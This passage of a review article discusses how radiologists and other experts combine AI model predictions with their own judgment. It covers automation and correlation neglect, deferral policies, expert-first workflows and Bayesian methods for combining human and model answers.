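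Changing the standard alters this result only slightly. Across six alternative analyses, the effect of predictions ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019. The harm was largest when the standard came from participants' own unaided readings of the film, because that standard favours unaided answers.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) classified the same radiologists' answers as right or wrong for all 15 findings that had predictions. Their accuracy was 90.09% without predictions and 90.61% with them. Most of these findings are rare, so a radiologist can score highly just by reporting that they are absent.

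Martin also found that radiologists who were less accurate alone benefited more, as did those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about half a percentage point more. The link with calibration makes sense, because people need to know when their own judgment is unreliable to make good use of a second opinion. However, it is only a correlation, and it was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

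### Where predictions helped and where they harmed

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the model confidently predicted that a finding was absent (a probability below 20%) and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also divided the cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy when the radiologist had been unsure and reduced it when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

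The results by radiologist confidence should be interpreted with some caution, because a radiologist's probability for the same film varies from one reading to the next. A radiologist who reports 2% once will probably report slightly more the next time. So even without a prediction, some confident readings would have become worse on a second attempt, and some unsure ones would have improved. The results by model confidence don't have this problem, because the model's probability for a film never changes.

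A system that learns to defer will often pass radiologists the films on which the model is unsure, and showing the model's prediction did harm on those films. Radiologists who are also unsure about them might still benefit from seeing the prediction. The two sets of results don't settle this, because one averages over the radiologists' confidence and the other over the model's.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same films with and without predictions. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88, which is clear automation neglect. The radiologists treated evidence of 4 to 1 from the model as if it were about 1.4 to 1.

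Automation neglect can't explain why predictions sometimes did harm, since a reader who only underweights the prediction still moves in the right direction. The behavioral model that best fits the data also includes *correlation neglect*, meaning that the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same film. When the predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

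The size of the automation neglect is less certain than its small standard errors suggest. Radiologists who report a probability of 80% may not be right 80% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided probabilities for this, the estimates became 0.60 for $b$ and 0.64 for $d$. The radiologists still gave the model slightly less weight than their own reading, but they underweighted both. Most of the gap between 0.26 and 0.88 therefore depends on assuming that their stated probabilities are accurate.

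### Radiologist or model, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out who should decide each film. A hospital can leave it to the model, give it to a radiologist without the prediction, or give it to a radiologist with the prediction. For each value of the model's prediction $s$, the best option $\tau$ is the one that minimises

$$m\,V_\tau(s)+C_\tau.$$

The expected loss from wrong decisions, $V_\tau(s)$, is measured in missed findings, and $m$ is the cost of a miss in dollars. The researchers estimated from the radiologists' treatment recommendations that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a miss. The cost of time, $C_\tau$, is $10 if a radiologist reads the film and zero if the model decides alone.

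Suppose the expected number of misses per film, for some type of film, is 0.14 if the model decides and 0.08 if a radiologist does. Deferring a film to the radiologist costs $10 and avoids an expected 0.06 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $167.

For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every film if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more films should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and the radiologists should read most of these without seeing the prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every film unaided, the most accurate policy would make fewer costly errors and save $4.90 of radiologists' time per film.

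Showing radiologists the model's prediction is rarely the best option, because either the model alone or the radiologist alone usually does better. When the model was confident that a finding was absent, seeing the prediction helped radiologists, but the model alone was more accurate and took none of their time. When the model was unsure, radiologists did better than the model, and they did better without seeing its prediction. For learning to defer, this result supports deferring cases to radiologists without showing them the prediction.

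If radiologists were ideal readers, the best policy would instead be to show the prediction on most of the films they read, because an ideal reader can't do worse by seeing it. The case for hiding predictions therefore depends on the mistakes that radiologists currently make, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

The policy is also calculated from experimental data, and nobody has tried it on patients. It handles one finding at a time, but the model's confidence may be high for one finding on a film and low for another. Hiding only the low-confidence prediction could mislead the radiologist, as the deferral notice seems to have misled clinicians in the treatment experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Radiologists may also read films differently when they receive only those that are difficult for the model, rather than the mixed set in this experiment.

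### How experts can underweight predictions and still follow errors

Radiologists were much less accurate after seeing wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but this doesn't show that they gave the predictions too much weight. The same drop could occur even if radiologists give a good model too little weight. Any reader who doesn't ignore predictions entirely will sometimes follow a wrong one. For example, an ideal reader who is 80% sure of the correct diagnosis will abandon it after seeing misleading evidence of 5 to 1 against it.

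An expert who switches to the model's prediction in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, misses 60% of the chances to correct their own errors and adopts 40% of the model's errors that they had initially avoided. This behavior will look like too little reliance in a study of cases where the model is right, and too much in a study of cases where it is wrong.

A low weight on the model also protects confident experts much better than unsure ones. The table shows how strong the model's evidence must be before an expert changes a yes-or-no answer, assuming the expert gives whichever answer seems more likely. The last column uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, 0.26 and 0.88.

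| Expert's confidence in own answer | Evidence needed by an ideal reader | Evidence needed with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 109 to 1 |

An expert who is 80% sure will disregard almost any prediction, including many that should change their answer, while one who is only 55% sure will change their answer on quite weak evidence. In the wildlife-photograph task, predictions also influenced people most when they had little confidence in their own answers.

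Deferral makes the problem worse because the model's predictions are less reliable on deferred cases than on others. In the worked example of 1,000 chest films, the model was right on 86% of all films but only half of the deferred ones. If its false positive and false negative rates are equal, its label should multiply the expert's odds in favor of that label by about 6 on an average film, but should not change them on a deferred one.

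Suppose a radiologist is 60% sure that a deferred film is clear, then sees the label "pneumothorax" and assumes it is as reliable as usual. Even with the low estimated weight on the model, the radiologist's confidence that the film is clear falls to 47%, which is enough to change the answer. A radiologist who weighs every label this way relies on the model too little on ordinary films and too much on deferred ones. Showing a well-calibrated probability instead of a label would reduce the problem, because the radiologist could see that the evidence was weak.

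The weight also depends on how a system presents its advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave crowdworkers advice from one or more AI systems, each right 70% of the time. When several systems agreed, people relied on them too much, but a single dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. An estimate of $b$ from one display may therefore be inaccurate for another.

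### Learning what a confidence score means

Experts could adjust their reliance on a model's predictions if they learned from experience how accurate those predictions are. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this with an AI's confidence scores. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning from feedback what the confidence scores meant.

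The AI was right half the time. Some participants saw confidence scores that were above 50% for right answers and below 50% for wrong ones. Others saw scores that were too high, too low or reversed. When the scores were reversed, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
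| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence within a few dozen trials, but reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In the group shown reversed scores, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with another log-odds model. If the AI reports confidence $c$, a person believes that it is right with probability $v$, where

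$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=k+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The constant $k$ is baseline trust, and $w$ is sensitivity to the confidence score. After each trial, the person finds out whether the AI was right ($g=1$) or wrong ($g=0$) and adjusts both in proportion to the surprise, $g-v$:

$$k\leftarrow k+\alpha_k(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ depending on whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. At the start, $k$ averaged about 0.60 and $w$ about 0.69, so a confidence score of 90% made people about 89% sure that the AI was right. With the overconfident AI, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for $k$ and 0.05 for $w$. One error at a score of 90% would lower $k$ to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59, and the next 90% score would make the person only 82% sure.

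By the end, $k$ had fallen to −1.9 in this group and $w$ had risen to nearly 3. With these average values, people would trust the AI when its confidence was above about 66%. The best cut-off was 75%, so they had corrected much, but not all, of the overconfidence.

The task was favourable to learning. Participants got feedback immediately, and the scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. Li and Steyvers also point out that participants had no independent judgment to combine with the AI's. If a system defers only films on which the model has low confidence, radiologists see a narrow range of scores and can learn little about how accuracy changes with confidence.

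People can learn something about an adviser even without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, describe how a person can use the adviser's agreement with their own answers, giving it more weight when they were highly confident. An adviser who usually agrees with someone's most confident answers is probably accurate. This works if the two make independent judgments, but a model that shares a radiologist's mistakes will seem more reliable than it is. The method also works poorly on deferred cases if the radiologist has few confident answers to compare with the model's.

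Radiologists change how they use a model over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Rejections may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they stopped checking them as carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations without the radiologists' unaided judgments.

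## Counting the same evidence twice

The value of agreement between a radiologist and a model depends on whether they relied on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After a flag from either one, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the film, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. In that case, a physician who thinks it is 83% is showing correlation neglect, an error that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

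Correlation neglect can also make a correct answer wrong when the expert and the model disagree. Suppose the probability of a pneumothorax is 50% before anyone looks at the film, and a shadow on the film is evidence of 3 to 1 in favour. A model given only the film outputs 75%. The radiologist sees the same shadow but also knows the patient's history, which is evidence of 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, so the radiologist should answer "clear". The model's 75% should make no difference, because the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence multiplies the odds by three again, reaches 69% and diagnoses a pneumothorax.

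Counting the film twice is a particular problem for deferral because it gives less weight to the radiologist's extra knowledge, which is often the reason for deferring.

People make this mistake even in purely numerical tasks. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. One group saw four independent signals. Another saw one signal and three reports, each of which averaged that signal with a new one, so the first signal influenced all four numbers. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it, the median score was 0.68 in the group with repeated signals and 0.05 in the other. Tripling the payment for accuracy did not help, and participants did not improve over ten rounds, but the median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. Enke and Zimmermann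 conclude that people are more likely to notice the repetition when there are fewer numbers.

### A model of overlapping evidence

Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of seeing a prediction. An expert estimates a quantity $Y$, such as the size of a pneumothorax, and the loss is the squared error. Before seeing any evidence, the expert knows that $Y$ follows a normal distribution with *precision* $\tau_0$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher value means less uncertainty. The expert's evidence has precision $\tau_H$ and the model's has precision $\tau_A$.

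Both draw on a common pool of small, independent pieces of evidence, or cues. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the model's cues that the expert already has:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{cues that both have}}{\text{cues that the model has}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ everything in the prediction is new to the expert, and at $\lambda=1$ nothing is.

Let $\delta^*$ be the best possible estimate from the expert's evidence and the prediction together, and let $\hat\delta$ be the estimate the expert actually makes. The gain from assistance is then

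$$L_{\text{alone}}-L_{\text{aided}}=v(A\mid H)-\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^*-\hat\delta)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right, the marginal value of the model's information, is how much the prediction would reduce the loss if the expert used it perfectly. The second term is a penalty for misusing it. The two terms separate because the remaining error in $\delta^*$ is unrelated to the information available to the expert or the model, so any further error from misuse simply adds to the loss. Amin and colleagues prove a similar result for other losses, including the log loss often used to score probabilities.

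A perfectly Bayesian expert always chooses $\delta^*$, so the penalty is zero. The marginal value can't be negative, because the expert could ignore the prediction. A prediction therefore can't make this expert less accurate on average, no matter how poor the model is or how large the overlap is.

### The loss from neglecting overlap

An expert who neglects correlation believes that all the model's cues are new. The expert averages the prior estimate, their own evidence and the prediction, with weights $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$, which add up to $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$.

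To find the loss, think of a precision of 1 as one observation whose error has a variance of 1. The expert counts $\lambda\tau_A$ observations twice, once in the expert's own evidence and once in the prediction. The remaining $T-2\lambda\tau_A$ each count once. In a weighted average, an observation contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its weight, so those counted twice contribute four times as much:

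$$L_{\text{aided}}=\frac{(T-2\lambda\tau_A)+4\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

The expert believes that the loss is only $1/T$. Alone, the expert's loss would be $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. Setting the two losses against each other and simplifying shows that the prediction does harm when

$$\lambda>\frac{T}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}.$$

Amin and colleagues express the same condition as a threshold for the model's precision. If $\lambda$ is below one half, a prediction always helps. If $\lambda$ is above one half, a prediction helps only if $\tau_A$ exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$.

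For example, let $\tau_0=1$, $\tau_H=4$ and $\tau_A=2$. The expert's loss alone is $1/5=0.200$, and the overlap above which the prediction does harm is $7/10=0.7$.

| Overlap $\lambda$ | Marginal value of the prediction | Penalty for misuse | Aided loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0414 | 0.0006 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.0205 | 0.0042 | 0.184 |
| 0.7 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.0013 | 0.0177 | 0.216 |

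More overlap hurts because the prediction contains less new information and the expert counts more of the old evidence twice. At an overlap of 0.9, the prediction still contains useful information, but seeing it raises the expert's loss by 8%. The expert also becomes more confident, believing that the loss has fallen to 0.143, so asking experts whether a prediction helped them wouldn't reveal the harm.

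### Withhold, assist or automate

A third option is to let the model decide alone, with a loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. This is better than assisting an expert who neglects correlation when

$$\lambda>\frac{\tau_H\,T}{2\tau_A(\tau_0+\tau_A)}.$$

For the expert in the example, the best arrangement changes as follows when the model's precision increases:

| Overlap $\lambda$ | Expert decides alone | Expert sees the prediction | Model decides alone |
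|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | $\tau_A$ below 12.9 | $\tau_A$ above 12.9 |
| 0.7 | $\tau_A$ below 2 | $\tau_A$ from 2 to 4.8 | $\tau_A$ above 4.8 |
| 0.9 | $\tau_A$ below 4 | Never | $\tau_A$ above 4 |

With moderate overlap, the hospital should first withhold the prediction, then show it, then automate. The middle stage disappears when $\lambda$ reaches

$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)},$$

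which is 0.9 here. Beyond this point, either the expert or the model should decide alone, whichever is more precise.

Amin and colleagues say automation will eventually become unavoidable if models keep improving and experts don't learn to use them better. This is because experts misuse the model's prediction. An expert who used it perfectly would never do worse than the model alone. Hospitals could therefore postpone automation by teaching experts to allow for the overlap between their evidence and the model's, or by training models to supply evidence that experts lack.

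These thresholds apply to a whole task, but a rejector decides case by case whether to defer. It tends to defer cases on which the model is weak compared with the expert, and on those cases a prediction with high overlap is most likely to do harm.

### Yes-or-no decisions and trust

A radiologist usually has to decide whether a disease is present, which isn't a normally distributed quantity. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up by the same research group, adapt the model to yes-or-no decisions. The evidence still follows normal distributions, but on the log-odds scale. They also add a level of trust, $\beta$, which multiplies the weight the expert gives to the prediction. If the two answers are equally likely at the outset, a weak prediction can harm an expert who neglects correlation when

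$$\lambda>1-\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

At full trust ($\beta=1$) the cut-off is one half, as in the original model. At $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 0.75. Double counting has less effect on an expert who gives the model too little weight, so encouraging more trust can make decisions worse. If the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists applied to this model, the cut-off would be about 0.85 on their main estimates, but only 0.53 after correcting the radiologists' stated probabilities.

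Kong and colleagues show that when one answer starts out more likely than the other, as with most diseases, no prediction that does harm at even odds becomes helpful, and others may become harmful too. So the main result doesn't require a continuous quantity or an even chance of disease.

However, double counting alone does fairly little harm. By the accuracy formula, an expert who is right 80% of the time and fully trusts the model would lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy at even odds. The loss is this large only when the model is weak and just repeats what the expert already knows. The figure averages over right and wrong predictions, so experts could lose much more on cases where the shared evidence is misleading.

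A mistaken belief about the model's precision can do more damage. In the example with $\tau_A=2$, suppose predictions on deferred cases have a precision of only 1, but the expert still gives them a weight of 2. The aided loss becomes $(9+4\lambda)/49$, so showing the prediction increases the loss when the overlap exceeds 0.2, rather than 0.7. Even with no overlap, the prediction reduces the loss only from 0.200 to 0.184. Amin and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the expert knows how precise the prediction is.

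### Does overlap stay the same as models improve?

The path from withholding to assisting to automating assumes that $\lambda$ stays fixed while $\tau_A$ rises. Amin and colleagues justify this by supposing that a better model draws more cues at random from the same pool. If experts know 60% of the cues in that pool, they will know about 60% of the cues in any large draw.

The overlap between the model's evidence and the expert's can change if the model gets new kinds of data or experts change how they work. A model that starts reading patients' histories would overlap more with radiologists who already read them. It would overlap less if it started comparing the film with old scans that radiologists rarely open.

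Overlap can also differ between models on the same task. Kong and colleagues analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a chatbot's response. They estimated an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model. By subject, overlap was about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning. These estimates are far too low for double counting to do harm, and the chatbots did raise accuracy from 61% to 82%. This is only a weak test of the theory, since both chatbots were much more accurate than the participants were alone.

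The estimates also depend heavily on the method. A second method, which infers overlap from how people used the chatbots' answers, gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing their order. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method because it compares the human and AI evidence directly.

### Experts who learn or stop looking

Experts might learn to allow for overlap. Enke and Zimmermann found no improvement over ten rounds, but a radiologist may work with the same model for years. In the ChatBench data, Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that people ignored overlap completely, but could not tell how much people allowed for it. Their two methods gave estimates of 0.32 and 1, on a scale where 0 means ignoring overlap and 1 means allowing for it fully.

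Experts who see predictions might also gather less evidence themselves, which would lower $\tau_H$. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that this can worsen even a rational expert's decisions. In one example, a patient may have any of three conditions, and an expert without AI would pay for a diagnostic test. The AI can identify the severe condition perfectly but can't separate the other two. After seeing its advice, the expert no longer finds the test worth its cost. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, but the expert saves enough on testing to be better off overall.

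This doesn't contradict the result that a prediction can't harm a Bayesian expert, because that result takes the expert's own evidence as fixed. A hospital can't assume that. If radiologists look less carefully, they save time, but any extra errors harm patients.

### Estimating overlap in a hospital

To estimate $\lambda$, a hospital needs three things for each film: the radiologist's unaided probability, the model's probability and the true diagnosis. It would convert both probabilities to log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the disease before anyone saw the film. Call the results $\ell_H$ for the radiologist and $\ell_A$ for the model. Then

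$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_H,\ell_A\mid Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell_A\mid Y)},$$

where the calculation compares patients with the disease only with each other, and likewise for patients without it. This is the slope of a regression of the radiologist's log-odds on the model's. For numerical estimates, as in the original model, the regression runs the other way, from the expert's estimate to the model's.

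How often the two agree is not a good substitute, because agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no cases even if their errors are independent.

The regression can overstate the overlap between the radiologist's evidence and the model's. Both are less confident on hazy films than on clear ones, so their log-odds will rise and fall together even if they rely on different features. The ChatBench estimates could have this problem, because Kong and colleagues measured human evidence by the share of people who got each question right. Overconfident radiologists would also inflate the estimate, so the hospital should first check their stated probabilities against actual outcomes.

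The true diagnosis should come from something other than the film, such as a CT scan or how the patient's condition later develops. If a panel of radiologists made the diagnosis from the film, the same shadow could mislead the panel, the radiologist and the model. The hospital would then record the shared mistake as a correct answer and underestimate how often the radiologist and the model make the same mistake.

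The hospital should make these measurements on deferred films, since the overlap on those films may differ from the average. If it already displays predictions, it will have to collect new unaided judgments. To learn whether radiologists allow for overlap, it also needs their aided judgments, ideally with two models that overlap with them by different amounts. Radiologists who neglect correlation will give both models' evidence the same weight, while those who allow for it will weight each model's evidence according to its overlap with their own.

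## Collecting the expert's judgment before showing the prediction

A hospital can collect unaided judgments by asking radiologists to record an answer before they see the model's prediction. This also changes how they use the prediction. In a *prediction-first* workflow, the radiologist sees the film and the prediction together. In an *expert-first* workflow, the radiologist answers, then sees the prediction and may revise the answer. In a third workflow, the radiologist never sees the prediction, and a fixed rule combines it with the radiologist's answer.

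### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. A model gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

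| | Prediction first | Expert first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the model was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Second opinion wanted on findings that only the radiologist reported | 11% | 6% |
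| X-rays on which the radiologist found the model useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the model's prediction agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but it is a poor measure here because a radiologist who reported no findings would have been right 93% of the time.

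Seeing the prediction first raised accuracy by about 2 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 4 when it was wrong. With these effects, the two workflows would be equally accurate if the model were wrong on a third of findings. This is a rough estimate from a small group, but it suggests that the expert-first workflow would be more accurate for deferred cases like those in the wildlife task, where the model was wrong 42% of the time.

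The flags influenced radiologists who saw them early. In the prediction-first group, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points where the model's confidence reached 60% and a flag appeared. In the expert-first group it jumped by 11 points, but these radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any flags, so their jump must come mostly from the findings themselves. That leaves an effect of about 13 points for seeing the flag early. Flags had much less influence on findings that needed immediate care.

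Answering twice did not take noticeably longer, although times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The expert-first group still felt that the model slowed them down. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. They wanted a second opinion on 9% of the critical findings that they reported and the model had not flagged, compared with 22% in the prediction-first group. Disagreement with the model is a useful warning, and radiologists who had already committed to an answer seemed to take it less seriously.

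### The cost of commitment

The expert-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. They could have done better by following the model more often, since it missed about as many findings as they did (18% compared with 17%) but raised fewer false alarms. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and they cite earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision.

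This drawback mainly affects cases where the model is more accurate than the radiologist, and a good rejector keeps those cases for the model. In the worked example of 200 deferred films, a switching rate of 5% would correct one answer and spoil three. The radiologist would get 138 films right, compared with 140 without the prediction and 124 at the 40% switching rate. Committing to an answer first would prevent most of the damage from showing the prediction, but the radiologist would still get slightly fewer films right than without it.

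Other experiments also found that people who answer first are harder to mislead. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 crowdworkers who found the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering themselves, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking to request it.

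When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with one of the three obstacles. Overall accuracy was almost the same with obstacles (57%) as when the suggestion appeared immediately (56%). These averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, which cancelled the gain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three obstacles, so their experiment cannot show that answering first works better than a short delay.

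People liked and trusted the AI most in the conditions where its errors misled them most. The obstacles also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. This difference appeared mainly in the harder choice of a replacement, while the improvement in finding the right ingredient was similar in the two groups (21 and 17 points).

### Who revises, and why

Experience affects how readily people revise an answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants answered, saw a heatmap, answered again, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations (57%), close to the model's accuracy on deferred wildlife photographs.

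After seeing the diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3%. Accuracy changed as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified group gained as much from good advice and lost less to bad advice, so their reluctance to switch did not seem to hurt them. But the first answers concerned single images and the last ones whole examinations, so part of the gain may come from having seen more images. Many participants also used their phones, and they started at 52% accuracy.

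A revised answer may follow from a fresh look at the image or from simple trust in the AI. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents for their reasons. The residents rated mammograms of 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later, they reviewed each rating with the AI's output beside it. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings, or 9.7%, and gave these reasons:

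| Reason | Changed ratings | Changes in confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pointed out something they had overlooked | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgment | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

Of the changed ratings, 61% moved closer to the consensus of two experts and 37% moved further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance. Confidence rose more clearly, increasing in 16.7% of readings and falling in 2.6%. Some of that increase may come from correlation neglect.

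The residents changed about a quarter of their low-confidence ratings but only 3.6% of their highest-confidence ones. Answering first therefore protects experts least when they are unsure, as they often are on deferred cases. The study had no group that reviewed its ratings without AI, so Cîrlig and colleagues cannot tell how many changes came from a second look alone.

An expert-first workflow records radiologists' answers before and after they see the prediction, so a hospital can use its own logs to calculate how often they change their answers. The first answer is a fair measure of unaided judgment only if radiologists are as careful with it as they would be if they couldn't change it later.

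### Multiplying probabilities by error rates

If experts reject too much good advice, a hospital could leave the weighing to a formula. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine a person's label with a model's probabilities by Bayes' rule. They first estimate the person's error rates from cases with known answers. Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the probability that the person answers $i$ when the truth is $j$, and let $\hat p_j(x)$ be the model's probability for label $j$, corrected for overconfidence. If the person answers $i$, the combined probability of label $j$ is

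$$P(Y=j\mid M=i,\hat p)=\frac{\varphi_{ij}\,\hat p_j(x)}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,\hat p_k(x)}.$$

Suppose the model gives a film a 0.30 probability of pneumothorax, and a radiologist who has not seen this number reports a pneumothorax. The radiologist has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The combined probability is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.30}{0.80\times0.30+0.20\times0.70}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx0.63.$$

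If the radiologist had answered "clear", it would have been about 0.10.

The formula requires *conditional independence*, meaning that among cases with the same true label, the person's answer must be unrelated to the model's output. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that this assumption allows a fixed table of error rates to describe the person. The assumption fails if the radiologist has seen the prediction, because the formula would then count the model's evidence twice. It also fails if the same shadow misleads both the radiologist and the model.

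The error rates must also be those that apply to deferred cases. If the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are 80% on ordinary films but 70% on deferred ones, the correct result in the example is 0.50, not 0.63.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of photographs that crowdworkers had already labelled, and found only weak dependence between human and model. The table shows error rates for one model on each set.

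| Photographs | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 labels | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 labels | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The method starts from reasonable assumptions about the error rates, so ten labeled photographs were enough to estimate a useful combination. A hospital could fit the formula with little data, but it would need more to check whether the independence condition holds.

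These gains may not carry over to yes-or-no diagnoses. With two labels, the formula can only keep the model's answer or adopt the radiologist's. If the radiologist has 80% sensitivity and specificity, the formula adopts the radiologist's answer unless the model is more than 80% confident of the opposite. A rejector that defers every film on which the model's confidence is below 80% would produce the same labels. The formula still gives a probability, which helps if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

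With many labels, the person's particular answer matters more. If a model gives "bear" and "dog" similar probabilities and "cat" almost none, a person who says "dog" can settle the question, while one who says "cat" has probably made a mistake. A person's confidence can also make it worthwhile to combine their answer with the model's, because a rule can then overrule an unsure expert and accept a sure one. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) extended the Bayesian approach to account for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence.

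### Calling a second human

A simpler rule, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, needs no estimated error rates. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The study compared this rule with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. It simulated the tree by pairing people's unaided answers in every possible way.

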